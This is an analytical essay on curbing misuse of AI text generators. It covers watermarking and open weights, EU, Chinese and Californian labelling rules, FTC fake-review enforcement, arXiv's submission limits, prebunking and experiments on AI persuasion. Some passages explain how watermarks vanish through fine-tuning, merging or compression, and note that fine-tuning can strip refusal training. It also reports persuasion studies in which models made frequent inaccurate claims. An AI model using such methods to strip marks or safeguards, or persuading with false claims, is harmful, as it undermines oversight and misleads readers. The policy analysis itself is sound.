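SynthID-Text adds its mark in the program that chooses each token, outside the model's weights. Anyone who has the weights can therefore run them with a different program and leave out the mark. Google DeepMind (2024) said it would publish the method so that other developers could build it into their models, and has since done so. Publishing the method helps developers who want to mark their output, including those who work with open weights, but it can't make others mark theirs.

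A law that required every model's output to carry a mark, no matter who ran the model, would therefore make it very hard to publish open weights. A company that hosts a model can comply, but a university that publishes one has no control over what people do with their copies. The only sure way for it to comply would be to stop publishing weights, and researchers could then no longer do the work that depends on them, such as studying internal states or repeating old experiments.

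Some researchers have tried to avoid this choice by building the watermark into the model's weights. In *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2024), Gu and colleagues trained one model to imitate another whose output was watermarked. The new model learned to produce watermarked text without a special program for choosing tokens, but it lost this ability when the researchers fine-tuned it on ordinary text.

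*Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen et al., 2025) tested existing watermarking methods against changes that users commonly make to open models, such as fine-tuning a model, merging it with another and compressing it to run on cheaper hardware. None proved durable. This is a serious weakness because people make such changes for good reasons. The hobbyists who got LLaMA to run on a laptop, for example, had compressed it. A mark in the weights might disappear without anyone trying to remove it, and a determined propagandist could remove it on purpose.

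The EU's code seems to reflect a similar view. Its first draft, from December 2025, suggested that makers of open-weight models should encode marks in the weights during training, according to JD Supra's *EU AI Act*. The final code only encourages model makers to add watermarks at the model level, to make compliance easier for companies that build on their models.

### Secret keys and outside checks

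A secret key protects a watermark from forgery and removal, but it also stops outsiders from checking the maker's claims. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) shows how difficult such checks are without the key. In September 2026, Desyatirikov tried to tell from Claude Fable 5.1's answers alone whether the model was watermarked, as Anthropic says it is.

The test has a model copy some digits and then choose one of four fruits. Under SynthID-Text, the preceding tokens affect which word the model picks, so a marked model should prefer different fruits after different digits. The test detected the watermark in a small open model that Desyatirikov had marked. It found no watermark in Fable in any of the first ten set-ups.

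One possible explanation is the rule against marking the same context twice. If Claude's software counts the user's message as text already processed, digits copied from it will not be marked, and the test will be applied to text that carries no mark. Desyatirikov reproduced this failure on the open model but could not establish whether Claude works this way.

A redesigned test had the models rewrite a spaced-out 40-digit number without the spaces before choosing a fruit. On Fable, the probability of the favoured fruit now varied by 57 percentage points with the last digit. It varied by 7 and 12 points on two other Claude models, which Anthropic said had no watermark at the time. Under the rules Desyatirikov had set in advance, the result was inconclusive because Fable had refused 44% of the requests, and more often for some digits than for others. Such a large variation can also occur without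 a watermark, since an open model without one had varied by 59 points.

Anthropic then added watermarks to the two comparison models, and one of them showed a shift as large as Fable's without refusing anything. That makes the watermark the most likely cause. Still, Desyatirikov could not be sure even with some 13,000 answers, while someone with the key could probably have settled the question with a few pages of text. Outsiders also can't easily measure whether a watermark makes a model's writing worse, because they would need the same model without it.

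Publishing the key would solve these problems, but someone could then use it to write a threatening letter that passed as Claude's work, or to edit a generated article until the test no longer detected the mark. The European Commission's *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (2026), a study of the options for complying with the law, describes a conflict between making marks survive editing and preventing forgery. If a mark survives editing, someone can change what the text means while the mark stays in place. Marks that nobody can forge, such as a digital signature attached to a file, are easy to remove, and plain text has nowhere to attach a signature.

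Companies can compromise by keeping the key secret and testing texts for other people. According to *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, Anthropic's detector is in private preview for eligible organisations, such as regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers and educational bodies. This is better for research than total secrecy, but it again lets a company decide who may study its system. A student accused of cheating would have to take the company's word for how often the test is wrong.

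Members of the public mostly have no access. Byrne (2026), in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise*, reports that Scott Aaronson, who proposed the approach behind SynthID-Text while working at OpenAI in 2022, was "gratified" that the EU had passed its law but "disappointed" by the lack of effective public detectors. Ball (2026), in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, points out that a company can fulfil its duty to mark its output while the reader still learns nothing.

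A public detector with a noticeable error rate would invite false accusations, which is a reason for caution about releasing one. But without a public detector, the people most likely to receive a scam or a fake news story are the least able to check it.

### The EU's marking duty

*Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe* (2025) traces the proposal to watermark generated text to a French ethics committee in 2023. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies to mark generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can read, and to make the marks detectable. An amendment gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply. Jarovsky (2026) reported in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that this period has just ended. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever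 is lower for small companies.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) sets out one way to comply. Independent experts drafted it, and signing is voluntary. The Commission says about 190 companies and organisations had signed by the end of July. Together with the member states' AI Board, it has confirmed that the code is adequate.

Signatories must watermark plain text longer than 200 tokens and offer a free detector. They may restrict the text detector to verified experts while its results could mislead people. Until recognised benchmarks exist, they can demonstrate reliability with their own documented tests, which the authorities may review. By 2 February 2027 they must also make their detectors work together in some way. Someone checking a suspicious article now may have to try one company's detector after another.

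Companies have interpreted the duty differently. Anthropic marks Claude's text worldwide because it has no lasting way to limit the mark to one region. OpenAI decided to watermark text and code generated in the EU (Bonk, 2026, *OpenAI will add a digital watermark to text and code*). A mark limited to the EU would miss much of the foreign propaganda aimed at Europeans, because that text is generated elsewhere.

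The law requires less than either company does. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) exclude source code, very short outputs, grammar corrections and translations. Excluding translations matters because influence operations often use models to translate finished propaganda. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's highest court could interpret the Act differently.

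Under a separate rule in Article 50, anyone who professionally uses AI to write text published to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose that they did so. The rule does not apply if a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. It does apply to people outside the EU who direct such text at readers inside it, so it appears to cover CopyCop's French sites. But CopyCop's operators had already ignored Meta's licence and hidden their connection to Russia, so they are unlikely to comply with a labelling rule.

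### How far the duty reaches open models

The AI Act exempts free and open-source systems from many of its rules, but not from Article 50, which requires AI-generated output to be marked. According to the European Commission, this duty applies to anyone who releases a complete system, such as a chatbot, under an open-source licence. It doesn't apply to those who publish only a model, although the Commission encourages marking there too. If a company builds a service on Alibaba's Qwen, for example, the company must ensure that the output is marked.

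This seems a good place to draw the line, because the duty falls on whoever offers text generation to the public and can control how the service runs. A laboratory can still publish weights for others to examine. Unlike BLOOM's licence, the Act also exempts systems and models developed and used solely for scientific research, so researchers studying whether people can recognise generated text need not disclose which text was generated.

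The drawback is that the duty misses anyone who runs a downloaded model privately and doesn't care about the law. Cerqueira Da Costa (2026), in *Free, Open, and Untouchable?*, argues that regulators can't verify what open-source providers declare about their own compliance, and that developers outside Europe face no meaningful consequences. That is a fair criticism of the Act's enforcement, but a stricter duty on publishers of weights would not solve the problem for text, because the capable models already public would remain unmarked.

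### China and California

China's labelling rules, which took effect on 1 September 2025, also cover text and rely more on visible labels. A service that generates text must generally add a notice at the beginning, the end or a suitable point in between, and must put a hidden label in the file's metadata. The rules encourage watermarks but don't require them. Platforms must check for the hidden labels and warn readers about content that is, or may be, machine-made.

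| Law | Does it cover text? | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 50 | Yes | Machine-readable marks and a way to detect them; open disclosure for some published text |
| China, labelling measures | Yes | Visible notices, and hidden labels in files |
| California, AI Transparency Act | No | Marks and a free detector for images, video and audio |

Ordinary readers can see a visible notice without a detector, which they would need for a watermark. But the notice is easy to delete, and a label attached to a file disappears when someone copies the words into a post. Chinese services may leave out the visible notice if a user asks and accepts responsibility for labelling the text, but they must then keep a record of the request for at least six months. These records make misuse easier to trace than Claude's anonymous mark does, but they also give the authorities a way to trace critics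 who used a chatbot to write something the government dislikes.

California's AI Transparency Act, which the legislature postponed to 2 August 2026, covers images, video and audio from widely used AI systems, but not text. Californians who use Claude still get watermarked text because Anthropic applies the watermark required in Europe to users everywhere.

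## Fake reviews and arXiv: acting where the text arrives

Other measures act on the people who post text, the sites that publish it or the people who read it, rather than on the model or its output. They follow from Koplin's point that false text does less harm when readers are harder to fool, and they can work even when a propagandist runs the model on their own server.

In 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, tried two different approaches to fake reviews within six weeks, restricting a tool in one and conduct in the other.

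### Rytr's review generator

Rytr sold a writing assistant with 43 functions, including writing emails, blogs and story plots. In April 2021 it added one for testimonials and reviews. A subscriber chose a language, a tone and a level of creativity, typed in a few keywords and received up to three drafts. Subscribers paying $29 a month could generate unlimited text.

Rytr's drafts often included details that the user had not supplied, so almost anyone who posted such a draft unchanged would have been lying. The FTC's *Complaint* against the company, made public in September 2024, describes a user who entered only "this product" and "dog shampoo". The tool wrote a review as a delighted owner whose dog smelled better, shed less and had a shinier coat. Another user, who wanted a review of a roofing company, got one written as if by a roofer who had used the firm for over two years.

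Some subscribers generated far more reviews than an honest customer could need. The FTC counted 630 subscribers who had each generated over 100 reviews, including 114 with over 1,000 and 24 with over 10,000. In December 2022 one subscriber generated more than 39,200 reviews of "replica" designer handbags and watches, or about 1,260 a day. Another generated over 83,000 reviews for packing and moving services.

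The FTC charged Rytr with giving other people the "means and instrumentalities" to deceive consumers, which can make a supplier responsible for a deception that someone else carries out. It also charged that the review service was an unfair practice, meaning one that causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The FTC argued that the service had little or no legitimate use.

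Rytr settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's *Decision and Order* of 16 December 2024 barred it from selling or advertising any service "dedicated to or advertised, promoted, or offered as generating" reviews. The ban was to last 20 years.

The order probably prevented few fake reviews. It restricted what Rytr offered without changing what its software could write, so a subscriber might have got similar text from the product description function. ChatGPT could write reviews too. Rytr had also withdrawn the review function before the FTC announced the case. Nobody has reported what its heaviest users did next, so we can't measure how much of the activity moved elsewhere.

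Outside groups disagreed about the settlement. Consumer Reports (2024) urged the FTC to approve it because the service would likely be used to produce misleading reviews. The software industry association SIIA opposed it, warning in its *Letter to FTC on Rytr Order* (2024) of a "chilling effect" on the whole AI industry.

### Drafts, pencils and punch boards

Two of the five commissioners voted against the case, largely because the FTC had not identified any published Rytr review. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, Holyoak (2024) objected that her colleagues were treating drafts as finished reviews. A dog owner who read the shampoo draft might remember that her dog was shedding more than before, correct the text and post a more useful review than she would have written alone. Holyoak also asked why Rytr would offer three versions to compare if it expected people to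 post them blindly.

This is a good defence of the tool for someone with one dog, but it is much harder to apply to the person who generated 39,200 reviews of replica handbags and cannot have corrected many of them from experience. Still, the FTC would have had a stronger case if it had found some of those reviews on a shopping site. A limit on how many reviews each subscriber could generate would not have affected the dog owner, and would have fitted the evidence better than a ban.

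*Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024) concentrated on the law. The means-and-instrumentalities doctrine dates from a 1922 Supreme Court case about a company that sold falsely labelled woollen clothing to shops. The shops knew the labels were false, but their customers did not. The FTC later used the doctrine against makers of punch boards for illegal lotteries and against organisers of pyramid schemes who supplied misleading sales material. In Ferguson's view, the supplier in these cases either provided a product that was deceptive or useful only for breaking the law, or made a false statement.

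A review generator fits neither description because it can also help someone write an honest review. Ferguson thought the FTC's theory would turn sellers of pencils, printers and billboards into lawbreakers. He compared Rytr's tool to the Betamax video recorder. The Supreme Court declined to hold the Betamax's maker responsible for illegal copying because the machine had substantial lawful uses.

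Ferguson did accept that the supplier of a dual-use product can be liable if it knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will use the product to deceive. In one case he cited, a watch company licensed its famous name to a clock seller, knew that the seller was misleading buyers, and did nothing.

This test seems fair, but it gives companies that host text generators an incentive not to study their customers' accounts. Companies that do study them, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, learn more about their customers' intentions and may therefore take on more legal risk than companies that never look. The words "reason to know" reduce this problem, since a court might decide that tens of thousands of handbag reviews should have made Rytr suspicious, but the FTC did not build its case on that argument.

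### The FTC reverses itself

Ferguson had become chairman by 22 December 2025, when the FTC cancelled the Rytr order with the company's consent. In its *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the agency found that its complaint had never described a violation. Rytr had made no deceptive marketing material itself, and its product had honest uses. The usage figures did not establish that Rytr knew of any deception, or that anyone had posted the reviews. The unfairness charge also failed, because the FTC had not shown a likely injury or properly weighed the benefits.

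The agency's second reason was political. Under the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, it had to review past orders and seek to change or cancel any that unduly burdened AI innovation. Setting aside the Rytr order was the first time the FTC had acted on that instruction, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*.

The legal reason is the stronger of the two. The order applied only to Rytr, which had already dropped the function and had 42 others to sell, so it can hardly have restricted the company much. Any serious burden had to come from other developers' fear of similar treatment. That fear has some basis, since Holyoak had pointed out that companies watch settlements and adjust their behaviour, but it is hard to measure. Makers of general models had less reason to worry than makers of review generators, because nobody could plausibly say that a general model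 has no legitimate use.

### A rule about conduct

Ferguson and Holyoak had no objection to punishing fake reviews. In August 2024, a month before they dissented in the Rytr case, all five commissioners voted for a rule against them. The FTC's *Federal Trade Commission Announces Final Rule Banning Fake Reviews and Testimonials* (2024) lists what businesses may no longer do:

- create or sell reviews by people who do not exist, including AI-generated ones, or by people who never used the product;
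- buy such reviews when they knew or should have known that they were fake;
- offer payment or discounts on condition that a review is positive, or negative;
- publish certain reviews by insiders without disclosing the connection;
- use threats to suppress bad reviews, or buy fake followers to look more important.

The rule took effect on 21 October 2024. Each violation can carry a penalty of up to $53,088, according to Keller and Heckman's *FTC Warns 10 Companies to Comply with Consumer Review Rule*. The penalties matter because a Supreme Court decision had made it harder for the FTC to recover money for consumers in other ways.

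A business cannot escape this rule by switching models, as it can with many restrictions on the models themselves. If it posts an invented review of its own handbags, it breaks the rule whether the text came from Rytr, from Llama on a laptop or from an employee.

The rule also does almost no harm to science. It applies to businesses and to reviews published for consumers, so a university group can generate a million fake reviews to train a detector without breaking it. Nobody has to withhold weights, keep a secret key or retire a model.

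The weakness is that the FTC usually acts after readers have seen the reviews, and only if it can find who was responsible. Finding them should be easier for reviews than for propaganda. If one plumber has a hundred suspicious five-star ratings, investigators can start with the plumber, but an anonymous post about electricity bills gives them no obvious lead.

### What enforcement has achieved

The FTC took no public enforcement action under the rule for its first fourteen months. Then, on the day it cancelled the Rytr order, it sent warning letters to ten unnamed companies about possible violations (Inside Privacy's *FTC Issues Warning Letters for Violations of Consumer Reviews Rule*). The law firm DLA Piper (2025) took the letters as a sign that the agency would enforce the rule deliberately, not only when other investigations turned up fake reviews. Larger cases followed in 2026.

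| Date | Company | Allegations about reviews | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | TruHeight, which sells supplements that supposedly make children taller | Employees wrote reviews as customers; buyers got discounts for five stars | $750,000 payment and a ban on fake or incentivised reviews |
| May 2026 | Premium Home Service, a supposed local repair business | Staff and relatives wrote reviews, and the company bought more | Lawsuit seeking civil penalties |
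| November 2026 | Shein, a clothing retailer | The company misled shoppers about the authenticity of reviews | $100 million settlement, which also covers delivery times and cotton |

The three cases are mostly about old-fashioned fraud. The Department of Justice alleges that Premium Home Service created over 15,000 fake business profiles on Google, with local telephone numbers that led to overseas call centres. Inside Privacy's *FTC and DOJ Continue Focus on Consumer Reviews Rule* adds that the company employed no technicians. Better detection of machine-written text would have done little to help customers who called those numbers.

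The FTC's *Complaint* against TruHeight describes about 176 fake Facebook and Instagram profiles, which a contractor ran with software to post comments written by ChatGPT. One of the company's founders told the contractor to use VPNs and different internet addresses so that Facebook would not notice. In October 2023 the founder complained that Facebook had suspended almost 50 of the accounts in a week and that the accounts did not sound like real people.

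The contractor was not worried, since by his count 97 accounts still worked, about as many as he had expected, and only 15 in 100 comments had been flagged. Facebook's enforcement made the scheme harder to run but still workable. The exchange is unusually good evidence because the contractor was reporting to a dissatisfied client, though he also had a reason to make his results look good.

The FTC challenged the employees' reviews and the discounts under the new rule, but the ChatGPT comments under the general ban on deception. This may be because the rule defines a consumer review as one on a site or platform that exists at least partly to collect such evaluations, which might not include replies under a company's own Facebook posts. It may also be because the comments dated from 2023, before the rule took effect. If the definition is the reason, a seller could avoid the rule's penalties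 by posting as invented customers in the comments instead of on a review page.

D'Innocenzio (2026), in *Shein to pay $100 million to settle Federal Trade Commission allegations*, reports that Shein admitted no liability and still disputes parts of the FTC's account. The $100 million covers so many complaints that we can infer little from it about what fake reviews cost a company.

These cases show that the FTC enforces the rule, but not that fake reviews have become less common. Showing that would require comparing the share of fake reviews before and after October 2024, preferably alongside a similar comparison for a country whose law had not changed. A few cases in two years may not deter a small seller who expects never to be caught.

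Platforms could remove many more fake reviews than a regulator, but they do not always profit from doing so. UCLA Anderson Review describes a 2025 study by Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li that modelled the effects of different policies on Amazon. Quietly finding and removing fake reviews, as Amazon does, hurt the platform's revenue most in the short run, because the platform lost inflated sales without gaining shoppers' trust. The most profitable policy was to convince the public that it policed reviews strictly while blocking only enough fake reviews to be believed. This modelled result is not evidence that Amazon does so, but it is a reason to want outsiders to check.

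### arXiv closes some doors

arXiv is a free repository where scientists post papers, usually before peer review. Volunteer moderators check that a submission is on topic and looks like research, but they do not referee it. This openness made arXiv vulnerable when text generators made it easy to produce something that looks like a paper.

On 31 October 2025, arXiv announced that its computer science section would take review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had accepted them through peer review. Review articles survey existing work and position papers argue for a view. Neither needs an experiment, so a text generator can produce a passable one in an afternoon. arXiv said it was receiving hundreds of review articles a month, most of them little more than annotated bibliographies. It described the change as one of practice rather than policy, because its formal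 policy had never promised to accept such papers and moderators had admitted them at their discretion.

In January 2026 arXiv also made it harder for new authors to submit. Until then, an email address from a university or research institute had often been enough. A newcomer now needs either both such an address and an earlier arXiv paper in the same field, or a personal endorsement from an established author. From February, arXiv also required a full English version of papers written in other languages, instead of only an English abstract. This added work for some authors, though the change was not aimed at generated text in particular.

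Most people who submitted these papers were probably careless, not malicious. A careless author asks a chatbot for a survey of a fashionable subject and submits it without checking the references, hoping to add a publication to a CV. A malicious one invents data or tries to make a false claim about a medicine look like science. The new rules work better against carelessness. Someone who has spent an afternoon on a paper may give up when asked to find an endorser or wait months for referees, but a determined fraudster can recruit a co-author who already has an account. The October rule also covers only reviews and position papers, so it does not apply to fabricated experiments.

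The rules also keep out people who have done nothing wrong. A doctoral student with a university address but no earlier paper must now find someone to vouch for her. That is easy in a large department but much harder at a small university where nobody posts on arXiv, or for an independent researcher. Lawyers and philosophers who write about computing are more likely to write position papers than to run experiments. An essay on whether a company should publish a model's weights, for example, might have to wait until a conference accepts it.

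The loss is smaller than a ban would cause, because authors can post the same paper on their own websites or in other repositories, and arXiv still accepts reviews and position papers that have passed peer review. But computer scientists look for new work on arXiv, and a survey of a fast-moving subject may be out of date by the time peer review is finished. The output of text generators has made an open repository less open, although nobody restricted any model.

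arXiv could have tried to screen for machine-written text instead, but a detector would also have flagged some honest authors. A rule about the type of paper at least treats every author alike. The endorsement rule does not, because it favours people who already have connections, and arXiv would do well to find out how many sound papers it keeps away.

### Warning readers in advance

Readers can become more sceptical without anyone's permission. The best-tested way to help them is "prebunking", which shows people how a manipulative technique works before they encounter it. Prebunking doesn't require knowing whether a machine wrote the text.

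Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues ran the largest well-known field trial on YouTube and published it in 2022. They used advertising slots to show people short videos about tricks such as emotional language and false choices between two options. Within a day, YouTube showed a one-question test to some viewers and to a comparison group. Across about 22,600 answers, the videos improved recognition of the tricks by about 5% on average. The effect is small, but an advertisement can reach millions of people cheaply.

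A later trial on Instagram, published in 2025, found a much larger and longer-lasting effect. Sander van der Linden and colleagues showed a 19-second video about emotional manipulation to about 375,000 users in the United Kingdom. People who had seen it were 21 percentage points better than a comparison group at identifying manipulation in a headline, and the researchers still found an effect five months later. However, only 806 people answered the quiz that measured this, and they may have been unusually attentive. The YouTube result is therefore a safer guide to the size of the effect, although the Instagram trial is better evidence that it can last.

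Longer training in media literacy also appears to work. Priyadarshi Amar and colleagues tested a four-month school course on health misinformation in a randomised trial with about 13,500 students in 583 villages in the Indian state of Bihar. The students became better at telling true claims from false ones, and the improvement lasted at least four months after the course. They also became better at judging political claims, which the course had not covered, and their parents improved too. This is stronger evidence than a quiz taken minutes after a lesson, but few governments will set aside four months of school time for such a course.

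A 2024 meta-analysis by Guanxiong Huang and colleagues combined 49 experiments with about 81,000 participants. On average, literacy training improved resistance to misinformation by 0.6 standard deviations, a sizeable effect. It improved people's ability to tell true from false by 0.76 but reduced belief in false claims by only 0.27, so people seem to learn the skill more readily than they give up a belief.

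This training works better against some misuses of text generators than others. It could help a reader who sees an angry invented story about a politician. It would help less with the Iranian operators' long, sober articles, which looked like ordinary journalism, and hardly at all with a review that calmly praises a kettle. The useful habit in such cases is checking who is writing, which a short video about emotional language does not teach.

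### Checking what platforms remove

Platforms decide which posts, accounts and reviews to remove, and outsiders mostly have to trust them. The European Union's Digital Services Act lets researchers check some of this. Platforms must explain their removals to the users affected, and all but the smallest must also send these explanations to a public database. Researchers can count the entries and compare companies, but they cannot tell whether a removal was right because the database does not include the removed post.

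The Act also lets researchers who study risks to society ask the largest platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, for data that is already public, such as posts and how many people saw them. Since 29 October 2025, researchers that a national regulator has vetted can also request internal data. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can keep the data secure. With this access, a university group could examine a sample of removed posts and estimate how many were fake, or estimate how many fakes the platform had missed.

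In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too burdensome for researchers to get public data. That December it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access. A platform can also ask the regulator to change a request for internal data that the platform does not hold or cannot share without endangering security or trade secrets. An audit of removals therefore depends on the platform having kept what it removed.

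## Koplin's argument: when may openness give way?

Koplin argues against leaving text generators open and relying only on rules against fake reviews and lessons for readers, even though these measures hinder science very little. He published his article in 2023 but wrote it well before the release of ChatGPT. His argument has five steps.

1. AI researchers value openness, as biologists do, so one might allow only those measures that leave it intact.
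2. Suppose scientists found an easy way to make a pathogen as deadly, contagious and untreatable as smallpox, and terrorists were very likely to use it. Insisting on publication would be absurd.
3. Openness therefore does not always come before other values.
4. Since it can give way, we have to weigh it against the harm from misuse, and for that we need an account of why openness matters and how much.
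5. Limits on release achieve little if someone else soon publishes an equivalent. They belong in a wider "web of prevention", which runs from decisions about what to research to the education of readers.

The smallpox example refutes an absolute rule of openness, but few people who wanted OpenAI to release GPT-2 believed in one. Most of them thought the model was not very dangerous, or that withholding it would not work.

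The fourth step does not follow automatically from the third. Many people think that one may break a promise to save a life, but not for a minor convenience. Someone could likewise think that openness should give way only to prevent a catastrophe. That person could accept the smallpox example and still refuse to give up open weights to reduce fake reviews. Koplin himself says the example shows only that openness is not inviolable, and he adds that the stakes are seldom so one-sided.

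His example is also easy to judge because the harm is enormous, the recipe is simple, the attackers are eager and there is no treatment. Text generators are also simple to misuse, and some people are eager to misuse them. But a false article does far less damage than a case of smallpox, and its readers have some defences. The argument for restriction therefore depends on how much harm builds up over many articles. Koplin thinks this harm could be substantial, because disinformation makes it harder for people to act on their own values and for voters to make informed choices. He writes that there are strong reasons not to develop or release an AI discovery that would devastate a political system. That seems right, but it leaves open whether any text generator would do that much damage.

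### Szilard, mousepox and the biosecurity board

Koplin's precedents come from physics and biology. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard hesitated to publish his work on the nuclear chain reaction because he saw where it could lead. While he was deciding, scientists in France published a similar discovery, so his restraint did not keep the knowledge secret.

OpenAI had much the same experience in 2019, when other groups rebuilt GPT-2 within months. In other respects the nuclear comparison is weak. Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023), in *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, point out that exploiting nuclear science for harm takes a government effort and rare materials that international bodies monitor, while individual researchers can adapt a language model. Most bomb-makers still lacked uranium even when physicists published too much, but a propagandist who has a model's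 weights needs little else except readers. Preventing misuse therefore depends more on release decisions for text generators than it did for nuclear physics, although a mistake does far less harm.

In a 2001 study, Australian researchers altered the mousepox virus to try to make mice infertile, as a form of pest control. The new strain unexpectedly killed the mice, including resistant and vaccinated ones, which raised the fear that someone could use the same technique to make smallpox that defeats a vaccine. Text generators can also surprise their developers. GPT-2 could imitate news reports although OpenAI had not trained it specifically for that task. A project's purpose is therefore a poor guide to its risks, and developers have to test the finished model.

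The mousepox case is less helpful for deciding what to withhold. A biologist can report that a virus became deadlier without publishing the method, but a developer can't withhold a text generator's capacity for harm separately, because the model uses the same ability to write persuasive letters and lies. The developer can train it to refuse harmful requests, but someone with the weights can undo that training by fine-tuning the model.

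Concern about studies like this one led the United States to create the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity in 2004. Its members, who come from several disciplines, write guidelines, recommend training and advise on whether to publish particular experiments.

The record of biosecurity controls since then is discouraging. After researchers altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between mammals, publication of the work was restricted for only a few months, until they had revised their article. A freeze on federal funding lasted until 2017. Withholding public money was evidently the more effective control, but it isn't available here, because private companies pay for most large language models. Grinbaum and Adomaitis add that the board's recommendations had no lasting effect on science, partly because they asked biologists to consider scenarios that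 were "highly unlikely but still credible", an instruction few scientists would know how to follow.

Grinbaum and Adomaitis still want to apply the board's seven categories of worrying research to language models. One category covers work that makes a vaccine less effective, which they translate as models improving faster than fact-checking tools and watermarks. Another covers work that lets a germ infect new species, which they translate as cheap models that let new kinds of people cause harm. Translated this loosely, the categories would include almost any capable text generator, so they could justify testing all of them but would not help a developer decide which one to withhold. Grinbaum and Adomaitis also accept that the classification could obstruct the online publication of models, and that less established teams might struggle to comply.

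### The case for openness

Defenders of openness can accept the smallpox example and still have a strong case. If only one company holds a model, only that company can judge how dangerous it is, and outsiders cannot tell whether the company is acting out of caution or self-interest. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) favour more restraint, but in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* they agree that openness lets outsiders see some of what laboratories are doing, which outsiders need in order to hold laboratories to account.

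Whittlestone and Ovadya warn that restriction could also give a few wealthy research groups and nations disproportionate control over AI. Restriction therefore carries its own risk of harm, beyond any inconvenience to science.

Another argument for openness is that defenders need the same tools as attackers. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, at first criticised OpenAI for withholding GPT-2, arguing that such models were not dangerous. When his own team published CTRL, he accepted that they were dangerous and argued that this called for more openness, so that researchers could expose misuse and guard against it. Both positions are coherent, but anyone who favours release whether or not a model is dangerous needs to show that defenders gain more from it than attackers.

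Finally, a release adds little risk if people can already get something similar. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen published their copy of GPT-2 partly to prove this point, and the argument is much stronger now that anyone can download capable models.

Most of this dispute is about facts. Whittlestone and Ovadya trace it to differing beliefs about the risks on each side, whether restriction works, and how soon more dangerous systems will arrive. Events have since settled the question of timing in favour of the people who wanted to practise caution early, but have given less support to the belief that restriction works.

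### When publication helps attackers more

Socher's argument comes from computer security, and Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether it also applies to AI. They compare how much a publication helps people who want to cause harm with how much it helps people who want to prevent it.

How much publication helps attackers depends on whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. It makes the most difference to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply a result but not to produce it. Publishing a model's weights widens this zone to include people who could not afford to train a model. John Mark Dougan seems to be in this zone, since he could run a downloaded model on a server in Moscow but was still calling for Russia to train its own.

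Publication helps defenders if they did not already know of the problem, if it leads more people to work on a solution, and if a solution exists that they can spread cheaply. The fields differ most on this last condition.

| What someone publishes | What defenders can do | Whom publication tends to help |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw in software | Write a patch, often within weeks, that may install itself | Defenders, once the maker has had time |
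| A way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key | Replace the locks, building by building | Attackers |
| The design of a uranium centrifuge | Very little, since it does not help anyone build a better bunker | Attackers |
| A way to imitate human speech or writing | Change how people decide whom to trust | Attackers in many cases, they tentatively argue |

AI belongs near the bottom of the table because people who misuse it often exploit ordinary social habits. In 2019, criminals used generated speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. This worked because people recognise one another by voice, a habit that is useful and very hard to change. Telling the public to be suspicious also has a serious drawback, because people may stop believing true reports.

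Shevlane and Dafoe also doubt that detectors will solve the problem, because attackers can use a public detector to discard whatever it catches. The team behind Grover found that articles filtered this way were harder to detect until the team retrained the detector on them. The largest defenders, such as Facebook, employ AI researchers who could probably make the relevant discovery themselves, so these defenders need publication less than a small-time fraudster does.

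This last point does not account for smaller defenders. The French researchers who studied CopyCop's articles relied on open weights and could not have trained comparable models themselves. Detectors have also improved since 2020. But the argument about social habits has held up well, since software updates cannot make readers check who wrote an article. Shevlane and Dafoe consider only the security benefits of openness, so a publication that helps attackers more than defenders may still be worth having for other reasons.

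### What conversations with AI can do

Koplin's evidence of harm came from 2019 surveys on whether readers trusted generated articles. Much larger experiments have since measured whether people change their minds.

Before the 2024 presidential election, Hause Lin, David Rand and colleagues matched 2,306 US citizens with chatbots that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump over three rounds of messages. Support for the chatbot's candidate rose by about 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025). This is more than the average political advertisement achieves, and about a third of the effect remained a month later. In a similar experiment on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, the shift reached double digits, perhaps because fewer people had firm views. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them,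 as Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) notes, so the results may not apply to a campaign that hides its attempt to persuade.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, using 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with a statement before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. Talking with GPT-4o moved opinions 41% further than reading a 200-word message it had written. The models persuaded best when told to supply facts and evidence, but the claims they made were often wrong. Under these instructions, one version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other instructions.

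Their most important result for decisions about release concerns a small open-weight model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, which moved opinions by about 6 points. When the researchers had it draft at least 12 replies at every turn and a second model chose the one most likely to persuade, the effect rose to about 9 points, roughly equal to that of a GPT-4o version from August 2024. A company that withholds its largest model therefore does not keep persuasive AI from other people. The method was not simple, though, because the second model was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained on 56,283 conversations through OpenAI's fine-tuning service.

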